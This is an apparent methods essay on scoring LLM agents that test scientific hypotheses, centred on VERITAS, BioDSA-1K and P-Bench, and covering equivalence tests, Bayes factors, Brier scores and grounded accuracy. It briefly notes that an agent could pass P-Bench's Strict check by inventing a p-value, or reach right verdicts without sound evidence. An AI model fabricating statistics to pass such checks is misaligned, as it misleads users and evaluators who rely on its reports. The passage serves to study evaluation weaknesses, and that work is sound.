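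Lakens also recommends setting the SESOI in the original units, such as points of ejection fraction. The value of d depends on the spread in the sample, so a fixed d₀ corresponds to a larger raw difference in a more varied group of patients.

All the VERITAS comparisons of scans from two groups of 30 patients use the loose value of 0.8. It is the only one of the three values at which groups of this size have enough power, so either of the others would make every non-significant result "underpowered". But 0.8 is a demanding definition of an effect that matters, and the rule doesn't apply it consistently. An observed d of 0.6 with 30 patients per group gives p = 0.02 and the label "supported", even though it is below the 0.8 threshold.

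Stoffl and colleagues checked how much the choice affects their labels by applying each profile to the whole bank.

| Profile applied to all hypotheses | Supported | Refuted | Underpowered | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 32 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Standard | 32 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| Loose | 32 | 23 | 4 | 5 |

Switching from the standard profile to the strict one changes five labels, and switching to the loose one changes four. All nine changes are between "refuted" and "underpowered". None involves "supported", because step 2 does not use the SESOI. The standard row differs from the answer key, which mixes the profiles and has five underpowered hypotheses.

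Two cardiac hypotheses concern correlations with body weight that nobody expects to exist. Both should be among the five that change under the strict profile, because the power to detect a correlation of 0.2 with 150 people is only 0.69.

Stoffl and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity to the SESOI is limited. Nine of the 64 labels depend on the profile, but 37 of the 64 are "supported" or "invalid" and can't change. The nine are therefore a third of the 27 labels that can change, and those 27 are the ones a power-aware rule is meant to get right.

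### Comparison with equivalence testing

Equivalence testing is a more direct way to show that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher sets a range, for example from d = −0.5 to d = 0.5, and runs two one-sided tests, one to reject effects below the range and one to reject effects above it. If both are significant at the 0.05 level, any remaining effect is probably too small to matter. In practice, the researcher only has to check that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the range. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test has a 5% error rate.

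VERITAS adapts its labels from *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (Lakens, Scheel and Isager, 2018). Combining an ordinary significance test with an equivalence test gives four possible outcomes, but these don't correspond to the four VERITAS labels.

| Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval within the range? | Conclusion | VERITAS label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter | supported or refuted, depending on direction |
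| Yes | Yes | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter | supported or refuted, depending on direction |
| No | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter | refuted or underpowered, depending on power |
| No | No | The data are inconclusive | refuted or underpowered, depending on power |

VERITAS replaces the equivalence test with a power calculation, and the two can disagree. Suppose a study finds a difference of d = 0.33 and the SESOI is 0.5. The next table shows the results for different numbers of patients.

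| Patients per group | p-value | Power at d₀ = 0.5 | VERITAS label | 90% interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.60 | underpowered | −0.04 to 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.80 | refuted | 0.04 to 0.62 |
| 80 | 0.04 | 0.88 | supported | 0.07 to 0.59 |

With 64 patients per group, the rule gives "refuted", but the data are inconclusive because the interval includes 0.5, so an effect that matters is still possible. The sequence of labels is also strange. From row to row, the observed effect stays the same, the interval narrows and the evidence for a nonzero effect gets stronger, yet the label goes from "underpowered" to "refuted" to "supported".

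Drug regulators encountered this problem decades ago. To approve a generic drug, they need evidence that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. Researchers used to provide this by showing that the difference was not significant and that the power was at least 0.80, which is essentially step 3 of the VERITAS rule. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) gives an example in which differences of up to 20 units are acceptable. Under the old method, a study that finds a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6 counts as showing equivalence. A more precise study that finds the same difference with a standard error of 2 does not, because the difference is now significant, even though better data should make equivalence easier to show.

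Schuirmann also compared the methods' chances of wrongly declaring two drugs equivalent. With two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, the chance is never above 5%. With the old method, it can reach about 10% in a medium-sized study, and the maximum approaches 20% as studies grow. In VERITAS, if the true effect is exactly as large as the SESOI, the chance of a false "refuted" is one minus the power, which is 14% for the comparisons with 30 patients per group and d₀ = 0.8.

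The rule can also be too cautious. In the chromosome example, the hypothesis is that the 13 tumours have a smaller share of tissue that lights up under contrast dye. Suppose they had a larger share instead, by d = 0.3. The difference is not significant, so the label is "underpowered". But the 90% interval for the effect in the claimed direction runs from about −0.79 to 0.19. This excludes 0.5, so the data count against the hypothesis despite the low power.

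### Effects that are significant but negligible

In very large datasets, step 2 becomes the main problem. With 10,000 people per group and an observed difference of d = 0.05, the p-value is about 0.0004 and the rule gives "supported". The 90% interval is 0.03 to 0.07, so the effect is too small to matter under any of the three profiles. A random person from the group with the higher mean would have a higher value than a random person from the other group only about 51% of the time.

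The sample doesn't have to be that large. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, researchers tire out one group of participants and want to check that this has not changed their mood. They set the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) at half a point on the mood scale, so any smaller difference doesn't matter. If the observed difference is 0.32 points, the result is inconclusive with 15 people per group. With 200 per group, the same difference is significant at p = 0.003, and an equivalence test also shows that it is smaller than half a point. The VERITAS rule would stop at the p-value without comparing the difference to the SESOI.

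The slides for *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* warn against running an equivalence test only after a non-significant result. In studies with high power, nearly everything is significant, so the equivalence test would almost never be run. This is less of a problem for the VERITAS datasets because they are small. With 30 patients per group, only an observed d above about 0.52 is significant. It would be a bigger problem in a test set that applied the rule to national health records or web traffic, where even very small effects can be significant.

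A stricter option is a minimum-effect test, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie beyond the SESOI before the label can be "supported". The cardiac run on ejection fraction would pass, because its whole interval is far beyond the SESOI. But many true hypotheses would fail, because rejecting every effect below 0.5 takes far more data than rejecting an effect of zero, especially if the true effect is only slightly above 0.5.

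### Hypotheses that claim no difference

The VERITAS rule can't handle hypotheses that two groups are the same, for example that a generic drug works as well as the original. If the sample is large and the difference is not significant, step 3 returns "refuted", although the result agrees with the hypothesis. Swapping "supported" and "refuted" would not be enough, because a nonsignificant difference of d = 0.33 with 64 patients per group would then "support" a claim of no difference.

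All the testable hypotheses in the VERITAS bank claim a difference or a relationship, so the problem does not arise there. However, the results table abbreviates one hypothesis to "RV volume similar", while the bank states that healthy people have a significantly larger right ventricle than patients with dilated cardiomyopathy. The answer key's label, "refuted", fits the bank's wording, but an agent given the abbreviated version could reasonably reach the opposite verdict from the same data.

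No finite sample can show that a difference is exactly zero, so the hypothesis has to state how much difference is acceptable. *Bridging Null Hypothesis Testing and Estimation* describes the usual solution, replacing zero with a range of values close to it. The evaluator can then label the claim "supported" if the 90% interval lies within that range and "refuted" if it lies entirely outside. If the interval crosses a boundary of the range, the data can't settle the claim.

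This takes more data than many medical datasets contain. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a study needs 88 people per group to have a 90% chance of showing that a difference is within ±0.5, even if the true difference is zero. If the true difference is 0.1, it needs 109. With 30 per group, the chance is about one in five. An evaluator who adds claims of no difference to a set like VERITAS should therefore expect many of those claims to be unsettled unless the acceptable range is wide.

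### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is no effect

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 0.1 means the reverse. A factor near 1 means that the data hardly distinguish between the two. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore support "no effect" or show that there is little evidence either way.

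The claim "there is an effect" predicts nothing until someone specifies a prior, which is an assumption about how large the effect is likely to be. Suppose the evaluator expects effects in the claimed direction, with small ones more likely than large ones and most of them below d = 1 (half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5). With 64 patients per group and an observed d of 0.33, the Bayes factor is about 3 in favour of an effect. If the prior also allows effects in the opposite direction, the factor falls to about 1.6. The evidence is weak in both cases, but it favours the hypothesis that the VERITAS rule labels "refuted".

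Bayes factors and equivalence tests can also disagree. If the 64 patients per group showed no difference at all, the 90% interval would be about −0.29 to 0.29, and an equivalence test would rule out effects of 0.5. The Bayes factor would favour "no effect" by only 3 to 1, because the prior includes many small effects that the study could easily have missed. The results differ because the equivalence test checks whether the effect is large enough to matter, not whether there is one at all, as this Bayes factor does. For the same reason, the Bayes factor can still favour an effect that is negligible. With 10,000 people per group and d = 0.05, it favours an effect by about 29 to 1.

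A Bayesian analysis can also compare a credible interval with the SESOI, as in equivalence testing. Lakens notes that the two methods give the same result when the prior is flat and the intervals have the same width. The Bayesian method can include reliable earlier findings in the prior, which helps most when the new dataset is small.

### Which method to use

Power at the smallest effect size of interest is the right tool while the evaluator is building the test set, because it shows which hypotheses a dataset is likely to settle without anyone having to see the result first. It can also be a rough substitute when old run logs contain only p-values and sample sizes.

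For labelling results, equivalence testing is usually the better choice if someone can justify a SESOI. It has a known error rate and leaves little room for argument about priors. *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues) and Harms and Lakens (2018) present both equivalence tests and Bayes factors as ways to interpret null results. A Bayes factor suits cases where the theory behind a hypothesis predicts roughly how large the effect should be, or where the evaluator wants to grade the strength of the evidence. The evaluator should fix the prior in advance, publish it with the key, and check whether other reasonable priors would change the label.

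An evaluator could keep the VERITAS labels and change only how the software assigns them. For a hypothesis that claims an effect in one direction, count effects in that direction as positive and apply these steps in order:

1. If the run has no usable statistics, the label is "invalid".
2. If the upper end of the 90% interval is below the SESOI, the label is "refuted". This covers effects in the wrong direction, effects near zero, and effects that are significant but negligible.
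3. If the p-value is below 0.05 and the effect is in the claimed direction, the label is "supported".
4. Otherwise the label is "underpowered", which now means that the interval is too wide to settle the claim.

Under these steps, the example with 64 patients per group becomes "underpowered" and the one with 10,000 becomes "refuted". The results file would need to include a confidence interval, because the template in VERITAS's instructions to its agents includes the p-value, effect size and sample sizes but no interval. The evaluator would also have to recompute the answer key with the new steps before scoring any runs.

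## Scoring the final verdict

The simplest score compares the agent's verdict with the answer key. For VERITAS, this score covers the 59 testable hypotheses, and "supported" in the key counts as yes, "refuted" as no and "underpowered" as inconclusive.

### The verdict table

The usual metrics can all be calculated from a table of keys against verdicts. The table below uses the results that Stoffl and colleagues list for the GPT-5.2 team and counts each hypothesis once, under its most common verdict over ten runs.

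| Answer key | Verdict: yes | Verdict: no | Verdict: inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 29 | 3 | 2 | 34 |
| no | 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| inconclusive | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 29 | 18 | 12 | 59 |

Accuracy is the share of hypotheses on the diagonal:

accuracy = (29 + 15 + 5) / 59 = 83.1%

The published figure is 81.4%, or 48 of 59, which is one fewer than the individual results add up to.

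Recall is the same calculation within one row. It gives the share of hypotheses with a certain key that received the matching verdict:

recall for "yes" = 29 / 34 = 85%

recall for "no" = 15 / 20 = 75%

recall for "inconclusive" = 5 / 5 = 100%

The weakest row is "no", where all five errors are "inconclusive" verdicts. Four of them are on reversed controls. One of these controls states that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a higher ejection fraction than healthy people, but the data clearly show a huge difference in the other direction. The smaller open-weight models answered "no" to all four reversed heart controls that compare a diseased group with healthy people on ejection fraction or right ventricle size, so the errors reflect a tendency of the GPT-5.2 team rather than a difficulty in the data.

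Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, here 86.8%. *PULSE* (2026), which evaluates LLM agents on sensor data from cancer survivors, uses the two-class version because it gives both classes equal weight regardless of how common they are. The drawback is that each hypothesis in a rare class has a large effect on the score. One more error among the five "inconclusive" hypotheses would lower balanced accuracy by 6.7 points, compared with 1 point for one more error among the 34 "yes" hypotheses.

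Type I and Type II errors are the two ways of getting a decided hypothesis backwards:

Type I error = share of "no" hypotheses that the agent answers yes = 0 / 20 = 0%

Type II error = share of "yes" hypotheses that the agent answers no = 3 / 34 = 9%

These terms come from significance testing, but the rates aren't comparable with the 0.05 cut-off because most of the "no" hypotheses here are reversed claims about real effects, and a sound test should almost never lead to a yes on those. One of the three Type II errors is glioma_20, whose answer key is probably wrong, and another is the case where agents adjusted for tumour grade.

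Someone who uses the agent sees only the verdict, so they also need to know its precision, which is how often a yes is right. Reading down the columns, all 29 yes verdicts were right, but only 5 of the 12 "inconclusive" verdicts were. Precision depends heavily on the share of hypotheses that are true. Suppose an agent says yes to 85% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If half the hypotheses are true, 94% of its yes verdicts are right. If only one in ten is true, the same agent's precision falls to 65%. A test set full of textbook findings will therefore make an agent's yes look more trustworthy than it would be on speculative ideas.

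### Comparison with a constant answer

An agent that always answers "supported" would be right on 32 of the 59 testable VERITAS hypotheses (54%) according to the total that Stoffl and colleagues report, or 34 (58%) according to their answer keys for individual hypotheses. Its balanced accuracy would be 33% in both cases.

In one of Stoffl and colleagues' baselines, a single model receives the summary statistics for each group and gives a verdict without running any code. It scores about 56% with both GPT-5.2 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. They take this as evidence that reasoning over summary statistics is not enough. Always answering yes would score about the same, but the results for each dataset show that the model did not always answer yes. All the agents in this table use GPT-5.2, and the accuracies are averages over runs that returned a verdict.

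| Method | Heart | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes (individual keys) | 55% | 60% |
| No code, group summaries only | 85.2% | 27.7% |
| One script, ready-made table of measurements | 84.1% | 57.7% |
| One script, starting from the outlines | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Up to three rounds of coding | 96.6% | 53.9% |
| One model following VERITAS's phases | 96.9% | 35.1% |
| VERITAS | 78.9% | 83.2% |

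Every method easily beats the constant answer on the heart hypotheses, but only VERITAS clearly does on the brain tumour hypotheses. A method can therefore have an overall accuracy of about 70% while doing very well on one dataset and no better on the other than if it had ignored the data.

The comparison matters even more when one answer is correct in most cases. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tests a panel of LLM judges that predicts which of two versions, A or B, won a commercial experiment. The panel answers only when it is unanimous, which happened in 33 of 109 cases. In those 33 cases, the panel was right 75.8% of the time, while always answering B would have been right 93.9% of the time.

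Cohen's kappa builds this kind of comparison into the score:

kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Chance accuracy is the agent's expected score if it kept its total for each answer but assigned the answers to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for a perfect agent and 0 for one that scores exactly at chance. The panel's kappa was −0.10. It follows from the published figures that the panel answered A six times and was wrong every time. For the VERITAS table above, chance accuracy is 40% and kappa is 0.72.

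In the extreme case, every claim in a test set has the same correct verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tests LLM fact-checkers on claims that are all false or misleading, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The study sensibly treats the share of rejected claims as recall, not accuracy, and reports false support and "not enough information" in separate columns.

### Error rates in BioDSA-1K

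Wang and colleagues report Type I and Type II errors for five agents. CodeGen writes one block of code and then gives a verdict. ReAct alternates between reasoning and code. The "Reasoning" versions add a planning step that uses o3-mini. The paper reports results separately for each type of study, so the figures below are averages weighted by the number of hypotheses in each type.

| Agent | Model | Type I error | Type II error |
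|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| CodeGen | o3-mini | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| CodeGen-Reasoning | o3-mini and GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| ReAct-Reasoning | o3-mini | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents are conservative, because they miss true findings more often than they accept false ones, and that planning reduces both kinds of error. The way the error rates are defined weakens both conclusions.

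The agents can also answer "Non-verifiable", and neither formula counts that answer as an error. Suppose an agent gets 100 true hypotheses and calls 45 of them true, 15 false and 40 non-verifiable. Its Type II error is 15 / 100 = 0.15, about the same as the agents in the table, but its recall is only 0.45. An agent that answered "Non-verifiable" every time would have a perfect score of zero on both errors. For true hypotheses, three shares always add up to 1:

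recall + Type II error + share called non-verifiable = 1

A low Type II error therefore says little about recall unless the third share is known.

That share was probably large. When a CodeGen agent's code failed to run, the agent answered "Non-verifiable" about 87% of the time. CodeGen-Reasoning's code ran in only 58.2% of cases, so crashes alone would have led it to answer "Non-verifiable" for roughly 36% of hypotheses. If crashes were as common on true hypotheses as on false ones, CodeGen-Reasoning's recall was at most about 50%. The plain CodeGen agent's code ran in 76.9% of cases. After a rough correction for crashes, the two agents have nearly the same Type II error on the hypotheses where their code worked. At least part of CodeGen-Reasoning's apparent advantage therefore comes from answering "Non-verifiable" more often.

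The published Type I error rates may also be too low. In the category of studies that span many cancers, Wang and colleagues count 78 hypotheses and give ReAct a Type I error of 0.115, which is 9 out of 78. But the counts for all categories add up to 2,052, almost exactly twice the benchmark's 1,029 hypotheses, which suggests that they include both the original hypotheses and the false versions. Only 39 of the 78 would then be false, and no whole number of errors out of 39 gives 0.115. The most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues divided by all the hypotheses instead of only the false ones. If so, the real Type I error rates are about double those in the table.

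Publishing the full verdict table for each agent would have settled both questions.

### Unfinished runs

Some runs crash or time out before they reach a verdict. The headline accuracies for VERITAS exclude these runs, while end-to-end accuracy counts them as wrong.

The local version of VERITAS, which uses several small open-weight models, returned a verdict in 486 of its 590 runs on testable hypotheses, and 347 of those verdicts were correct. Its accuracy is therefore 71.4% (347/486) on completed runs and 58.8% (347/590) on all runs. For the GPT-5.2 version, accuracy is 81.0% on completed runs and 75.6% on all runs. Most of the drop comes from the brain tumour hypotheses, which often need survival models or regressions. On these hypotheses, the local version's accuracy falls from 49.0% to 33.7%.

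The published completion rates, 78.1% and 87.5%, can't be used for this conversion because they appear to cover all 640 runs and to count runs that correctly stop on an untestable hypothesis as incomplete.

Before comparing these figures with the baselines, an evaluator has to check that the baselines' denominators are complete too. Stoffl and colleagues state that the baselines always produce output, but that output may not include a verdict. If every run returned a verdict, the overall accuracy should equal the average of the published accuracies on the two datasets, weighted by 290 heart runs and 300 brain tumour runs. For the local model that writes one script from a ready-made table, this average is 63.8%, which matches the published figure. For the local model with three rounds of coding, it is 62.6%, but the published figure is 66.0%. The gap implies that about 73 brain tumour runs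 have no verdict, assuming that all the heart runs have one. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives about 44 missing verdicts.

| Method | Local, completed | Local, end to end | GPT-5.2, completed | GPT-5.2, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 71.4% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 75.6% |
| Up to three rounds of coding | 66.0% | about 58% | 76.6% | about 71% |
| One script, ready-made table | 63.8% | about 64% | 70.7% | about 71% |
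| One script, from the outlines | 63.2% | about 63% | 72.8% | about 73% |

VERITAS stays ahead end to end with GPT-5.2, by about three points. With local models, it falls behind both one-script baselines and scores less than five points above an agent that always answers yes. The claim that VERITAS beats every baseline in both model classes therefore holds only for completed runs. One of those baselines also has an advantage because it receives a ready-made table, while VERITAS has to measure everything itself.

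Leaving out unfinished runs can reverse a comparison between two versions of the same agent. Stoffl and colleagues tested the local VERITAS with outlines drawn by experts instead of by the image model. Accuracy fell slightly on the heart hypotheses, from 87.9% to 85.7%, and on the brain tumour hypotheses, from 49.0% to 47.3%. Yet overall accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.2%, because the mix of completed runs changed. About 78% of the verdicts must have come from the easier heart dataset, up from 58%. End-to-end accuracy with expert outlines can't have been above about 49%.

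Counting a crash as wrong is harsh in one respect, because a user can see a crash and rerun the agent, whereas a wrong verdict may go unnoticed. The best solution is to add a fourth column for unfinished runs to the verdict table, so that readers can calculate accuracy with or without counting those runs as wrong.

### Graded verdicts

The verdict table records a yes at 55% confidence the same way as a yes at 99%. Some systems record a degree of belief instead of a yes or no.

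Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, present a system that invents hypotheses about a dataset and tests them. To measure belief, it asks GPT-4o 30 times whether a hypothesis is true, and then another 30 times after showing it the results of the analysis. With n questions in each round, the average beliefs are:

belief before = (1 + "true" answers before) / (n + 2)

belief after = (1 + "true" answers before + "true" answers after) / (2n + 2)

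Suppose GPT-4o answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before seeing the results and 3 times out of 30 afterwards. Its belief falls from 25/32 = 0.78 to 28/62 = 0.45. Because the belief has crossed 0.5, the system records a surprise and looks for more hypotheses in that direction. The second formula includes the earlier answers, so it understates how much the model's opinion has changed. Even a switch from 30 "false" answers to 30 "true" ones would raise the belief only to 0.5. An evaluator who wants the model's final opinion should use the second round alone, which gives 3/30 = 0.10.

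The system is rewarded for changing the model's belief, whether or not the new belief is correct. Agarwal and colleagues found that 67% of its surprising findings also surprised people with advanced degrees in science or engineering, but that doesn't show that the findings were true. Treating repeated answers as a degree of belief is also a problem. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* warns that unanimous LLM judges may just be repeating one prior opinion, and its unanimous panel did worse than giving every case the same answer.

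*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) tests the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol with GPT-5.5 on questions about crystal structures. Under this protocol, the agent states a probability when it proposes a hypothesis and revises it whenever it records new evidence. It can mark the hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. If it can't test a hypothesis any further, it marks it as "dormant". For example, the agent gave one hypothesis about the ordering of atoms a probability of 0.45 and raised it to 0.83 after two tests. It started another at 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14.

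Every hypothesis to which the agent initially gave a probability above 0.7 was finally judged supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because the agent judges its own evidence and there is no answer key to compare its beliefs with.

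With a key, an evaluator can grade beliefs using the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better. Here are two imaginary agents on four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Agent A's belief | A's score | Agent B's belief | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| True | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.80 | 0.0400 |
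| False | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| False | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.60 | 0.3600 |
| Average | | 0.229 | | 0.111 |

If a belief above 0.5 counts as yes, both agents give the same four verdicts and have an accuracy of 75%. But B's score is much better, because A was nearly certain of its one wrong verdict and B was not. A's score is only slightly better than the 0.25 an agent would get by answering 0.5 every time.

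The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets the best expected score by stating what it actually believes. If it believes that a hypothesis has probability q of being true but states p, its expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected penalty is lowest when p equals q. This would not hold if the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference. An agent that is 70% sure would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1, so it would do better by exaggerating its confidence.

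Scoring the belief before and after the analysis also shows whether the evidence helped. For the hypothesis that went from 0.45 to 0.83, the score would improve from 0.30 to 0.03 if the hypothesis were true, but worsen from 0.20 to 0.69 if it were false. An agent that already knows the answer from its training data will start with a good score and have little room to improve, which accuracy alone would not show.

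The evaluator has to decide what the probability refers to, especially for underpowered hypotheses. If the key describes what the dataset shows, the agent can give separate probabilities for yes, no and inconclusive, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and the key. An agent that answers 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 when the key is "inconclusive" scores 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.24. If the key describes whether the effect really exists, as it can with simulated data, probabilities for yes and no are enough. A small, uninformative sample should then barely change the agent's initial probabilities.

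## Comparing the verdict with the evidence behind it

An agent can reach the right verdict without an analysis that supports it. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator has to score both the verdict and the evidence (the statistics or findings the run produced) and compare the two scores.

### Four kinds of run

In the cardiac run described earlier, the verdict and the evidence are both right. If an agent's regression crashes and it still answers yes to a textbook finding, it has the right verdict without the right evidence. An agent can also have the right evidence and reach the wrong verdict. In one case from *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair, but the agent still gave 80 out of 100 to the claim that having children makes affairs less likely. Both the verdict and the evidence are wrong in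 the VERITAS runs that adjusted for tumour grade.

Grounded accuracy is the share of runs in which both are right. Here are two invented agents with 100 runs each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right, evidence right | 70 | 45 |
| Verdict right, evidence wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Verdict wrong, evidence right | 5 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Verdict accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Evidence accuracy | 75% | 50% |
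| Grounded accuracy | 70% | 45% |

The verdict score doesn't distinguish between these agents, but they would probably perform differently on new research questions. Suppose the agents relied on prior knowledge whenever they gave the right verdict without the right evidence. If they had to guess in such runs on new questions, and guessed correctly half the time, A's verdict accuracy would fall to 75% and B's to about 62%.

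Publishing the two accuracies separately is not enough to work out grounded accuracy. If verdict accuracy is v and evidence accuracy is e, then:

v + e − 1 ≤ grounded accuracy ≤ the smaller of v and e

For agent B, this gives a range of 30% to 50%. The evaluator needs to publish the four counts.

### Comparing labels

In VERITAS, the fixed rule assigns each run an evidence label, and evidence accuracy is the share of runs whose label matches the answer key. The GPT-5.2 team scores 70.0% on evidence accuracy and 81.0% on verdict accuracy. Stoffl and colleagues conclude that producing correct statistics is harder for agents than interpreting them.

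However, evidence accuracy covers all 590 runs on testable hypotheses, while verdict accuracy covers only the ones that finished. The table also gives verdict accuracy over all runs.

| Team and dataset | Evidence, all runs | Verdict, finished runs | Verdict, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, heart | 90.0% | 78.9% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.2, brain tumours | 50.7% | 83.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2, both | 70.0% | 81.0% | 75.6% |
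| Local models, heart | 91.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| Local models, brain tumours | 36.7% | 49.0% | 33.7% |
| Local models, both | 63.4% | 71.4% | 58.8% |

When verdicts and evidence are scored over the same runs, the GPT-5.2 team's gap between the two shrinks from 11 points to less than 6, and the local team does better on evidence than on verdicts. On the heart hypotheses, both teams do better on evidence however the verdicts are counted. Only the GPT-5.2 team's results on brain tumours clearly support the claim that interpretation is the easier part.

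Stoffl and colleagues do not publish the four counts for individual runs, but they list the most common verdict and label for each hypothesis. Counting those gives the following table. It is only a rough substitute, because the most common verdict and the most common label may come from different runs.

| Most common outcome over ten runs | GPT-5.2 | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right, evidence right | 41 | 37 |
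| Verdict right, evidence wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Verdict wrong, evidence right | 4 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 13 |

The GPT-5.2 team reached a wrong verdict with right evidence four times. All four verdicts were "inconclusive" answers on heart hypotheses, three of them on reversed controls. The team reached a right verdict with wrong evidence eight times, always on hypotheses about the survival of brain tumour patients. For seven of these, the most common label was "invalid", which means the evaluator's software found no usable result.

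An evaluator can compare labels automatically and apply the same standard to every run. But the labels are coarse. Any statistically significant result in the claimed direction is labelled "supported", even if the agent measured the wrong part of the tumour or analysed the wrong patients.

### Comparing p-values

P-Bench has a stricter test. A run is correct on the Raw score if its decision to reject or not reject the null hypothesis matches the key. For the Strict score, its p-value must also be close to the key's. Miao and colleagues measure closeness on the z scale:

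z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

A p-value's z-score is the number of standard errors from zero that would produce it in a two-sided normal test. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96, and 0.01 becomes 2.58. The Strict criterion requires the agent's z-score to be within 0.5 of the answer key's. The z scale is useful because differences between raw p-values are misleading. A difference of about 0.1 hardly changes the evidence when p goes from 0.5 to 0.6, but changes it enormously when p goes from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁰.

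The answer key for the PTEN task is p = 0.0146 (z = 2.44). An agent passes with any p-value between about 0.003 and 0.05.

| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

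The figures are averages over three runs per task. On hard tasks, GPT-5.4 reaches the right conclusion nearly twice as often as it meets the Strict criterion, which also requires a p-value close to the one in the answer key. Doubling the permitted distance between the two p-values to 1.0 raises its Strict score on these tasks only to 38.4%, so most of the gap does not come from near misses.

Some of it may come from the Strict measure itself, though, which can fail a sound analysis when the effect is very strong. In the cardiac run, the t-test gave p = 7.33 × 10⁻²⁹ (z ≈ 11.1). An exact rank test on 30 patients and 30 controls can't give a p-value below about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ (z ≈ 8.5), even if the groups don't overlap. Both results are overwhelming, but their z-scores differ by more than 2.5. Miao and colleagues cap z at 5 in the reward they use for training, which solves this problem, but their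 formula for the Strict score has no cap. Strict can also be harsh when there is clearly no effect. In a trial of phone-based therapy for depression, the answer key is p = 0.876, and an agent that got 0.40 would fail.

An agent can also pass without a correct analysis. One that made up a p-value of 0.01 would pass every task whose answer key has a p-value between about 0.002 and 0.038. The score doesn't depend on the direction of the effect either, so an agent that mixed up the treatment and control groups could pass.

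### Comparing findings

Wang and colleagues compare the agent's findings with those of the original paper. In BioDSA-1K, an LLM judge receives the agent's observations and the list of supporting evidence that GPT-4o extracted from the abstract. The score is:

alignment = pieces of the paper's evidence found by the agent / all pieces of the paper's evidence

The five agents, which run on GPT-4o and o3-mini, score between about 0.20 and 0.25, whether the hypothesis is true or false. The benchmark has 1,177 pieces of evidence for 1,029 hypotheses, so most hypotheses have only one, and these scores mean that the judge found a match for roughly one hypothesis in four or five. Agents do best on simple frequency counts and worst on methods such as clustering and survival analysis.

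This measure can give partial credit and handle evidence that is not a p-value, such as "the gene was mutated in 12% of samples". But a low score is hard to interpret, because the agent may have done a bad analysis or a good one that differs from the paper's. The evidence may also contain numbers that GPT-4o invented. The formula doesn't specify how close a number has to be to count as a match, so that depends on the judge. The formula also has no penalty for false findings, so an agent can raise its score by reporting more findings.

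### Why verdicts can be right when the evidence is wrong

Stoffl and colleagues attribute the gap between verdicts and evidence to agents that write weak code but interpret its output well. In their view, an agent that fails to produce complete statistics can still draw the right conclusion from partial output. They cite a version of VERITAS in which every model has only 8 billion parameters. Its evidence accuracy falls from 63.4% to 19.0%, but its verdict accuracy on finished runs falls only from 71.4% to 65.9%.

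In the brain tumour results, the small models' evidence accuracy falls from 36.7% to 4.7%, while their verdict accuracy rises from 49.0% to 64.7%. Better interpretation of statistics is very unlikely to explain the rise, because these models almost never produced correct statistics to interpret. An agent that always answered yes would get 60% of the verdicts right on the same hypotheses.

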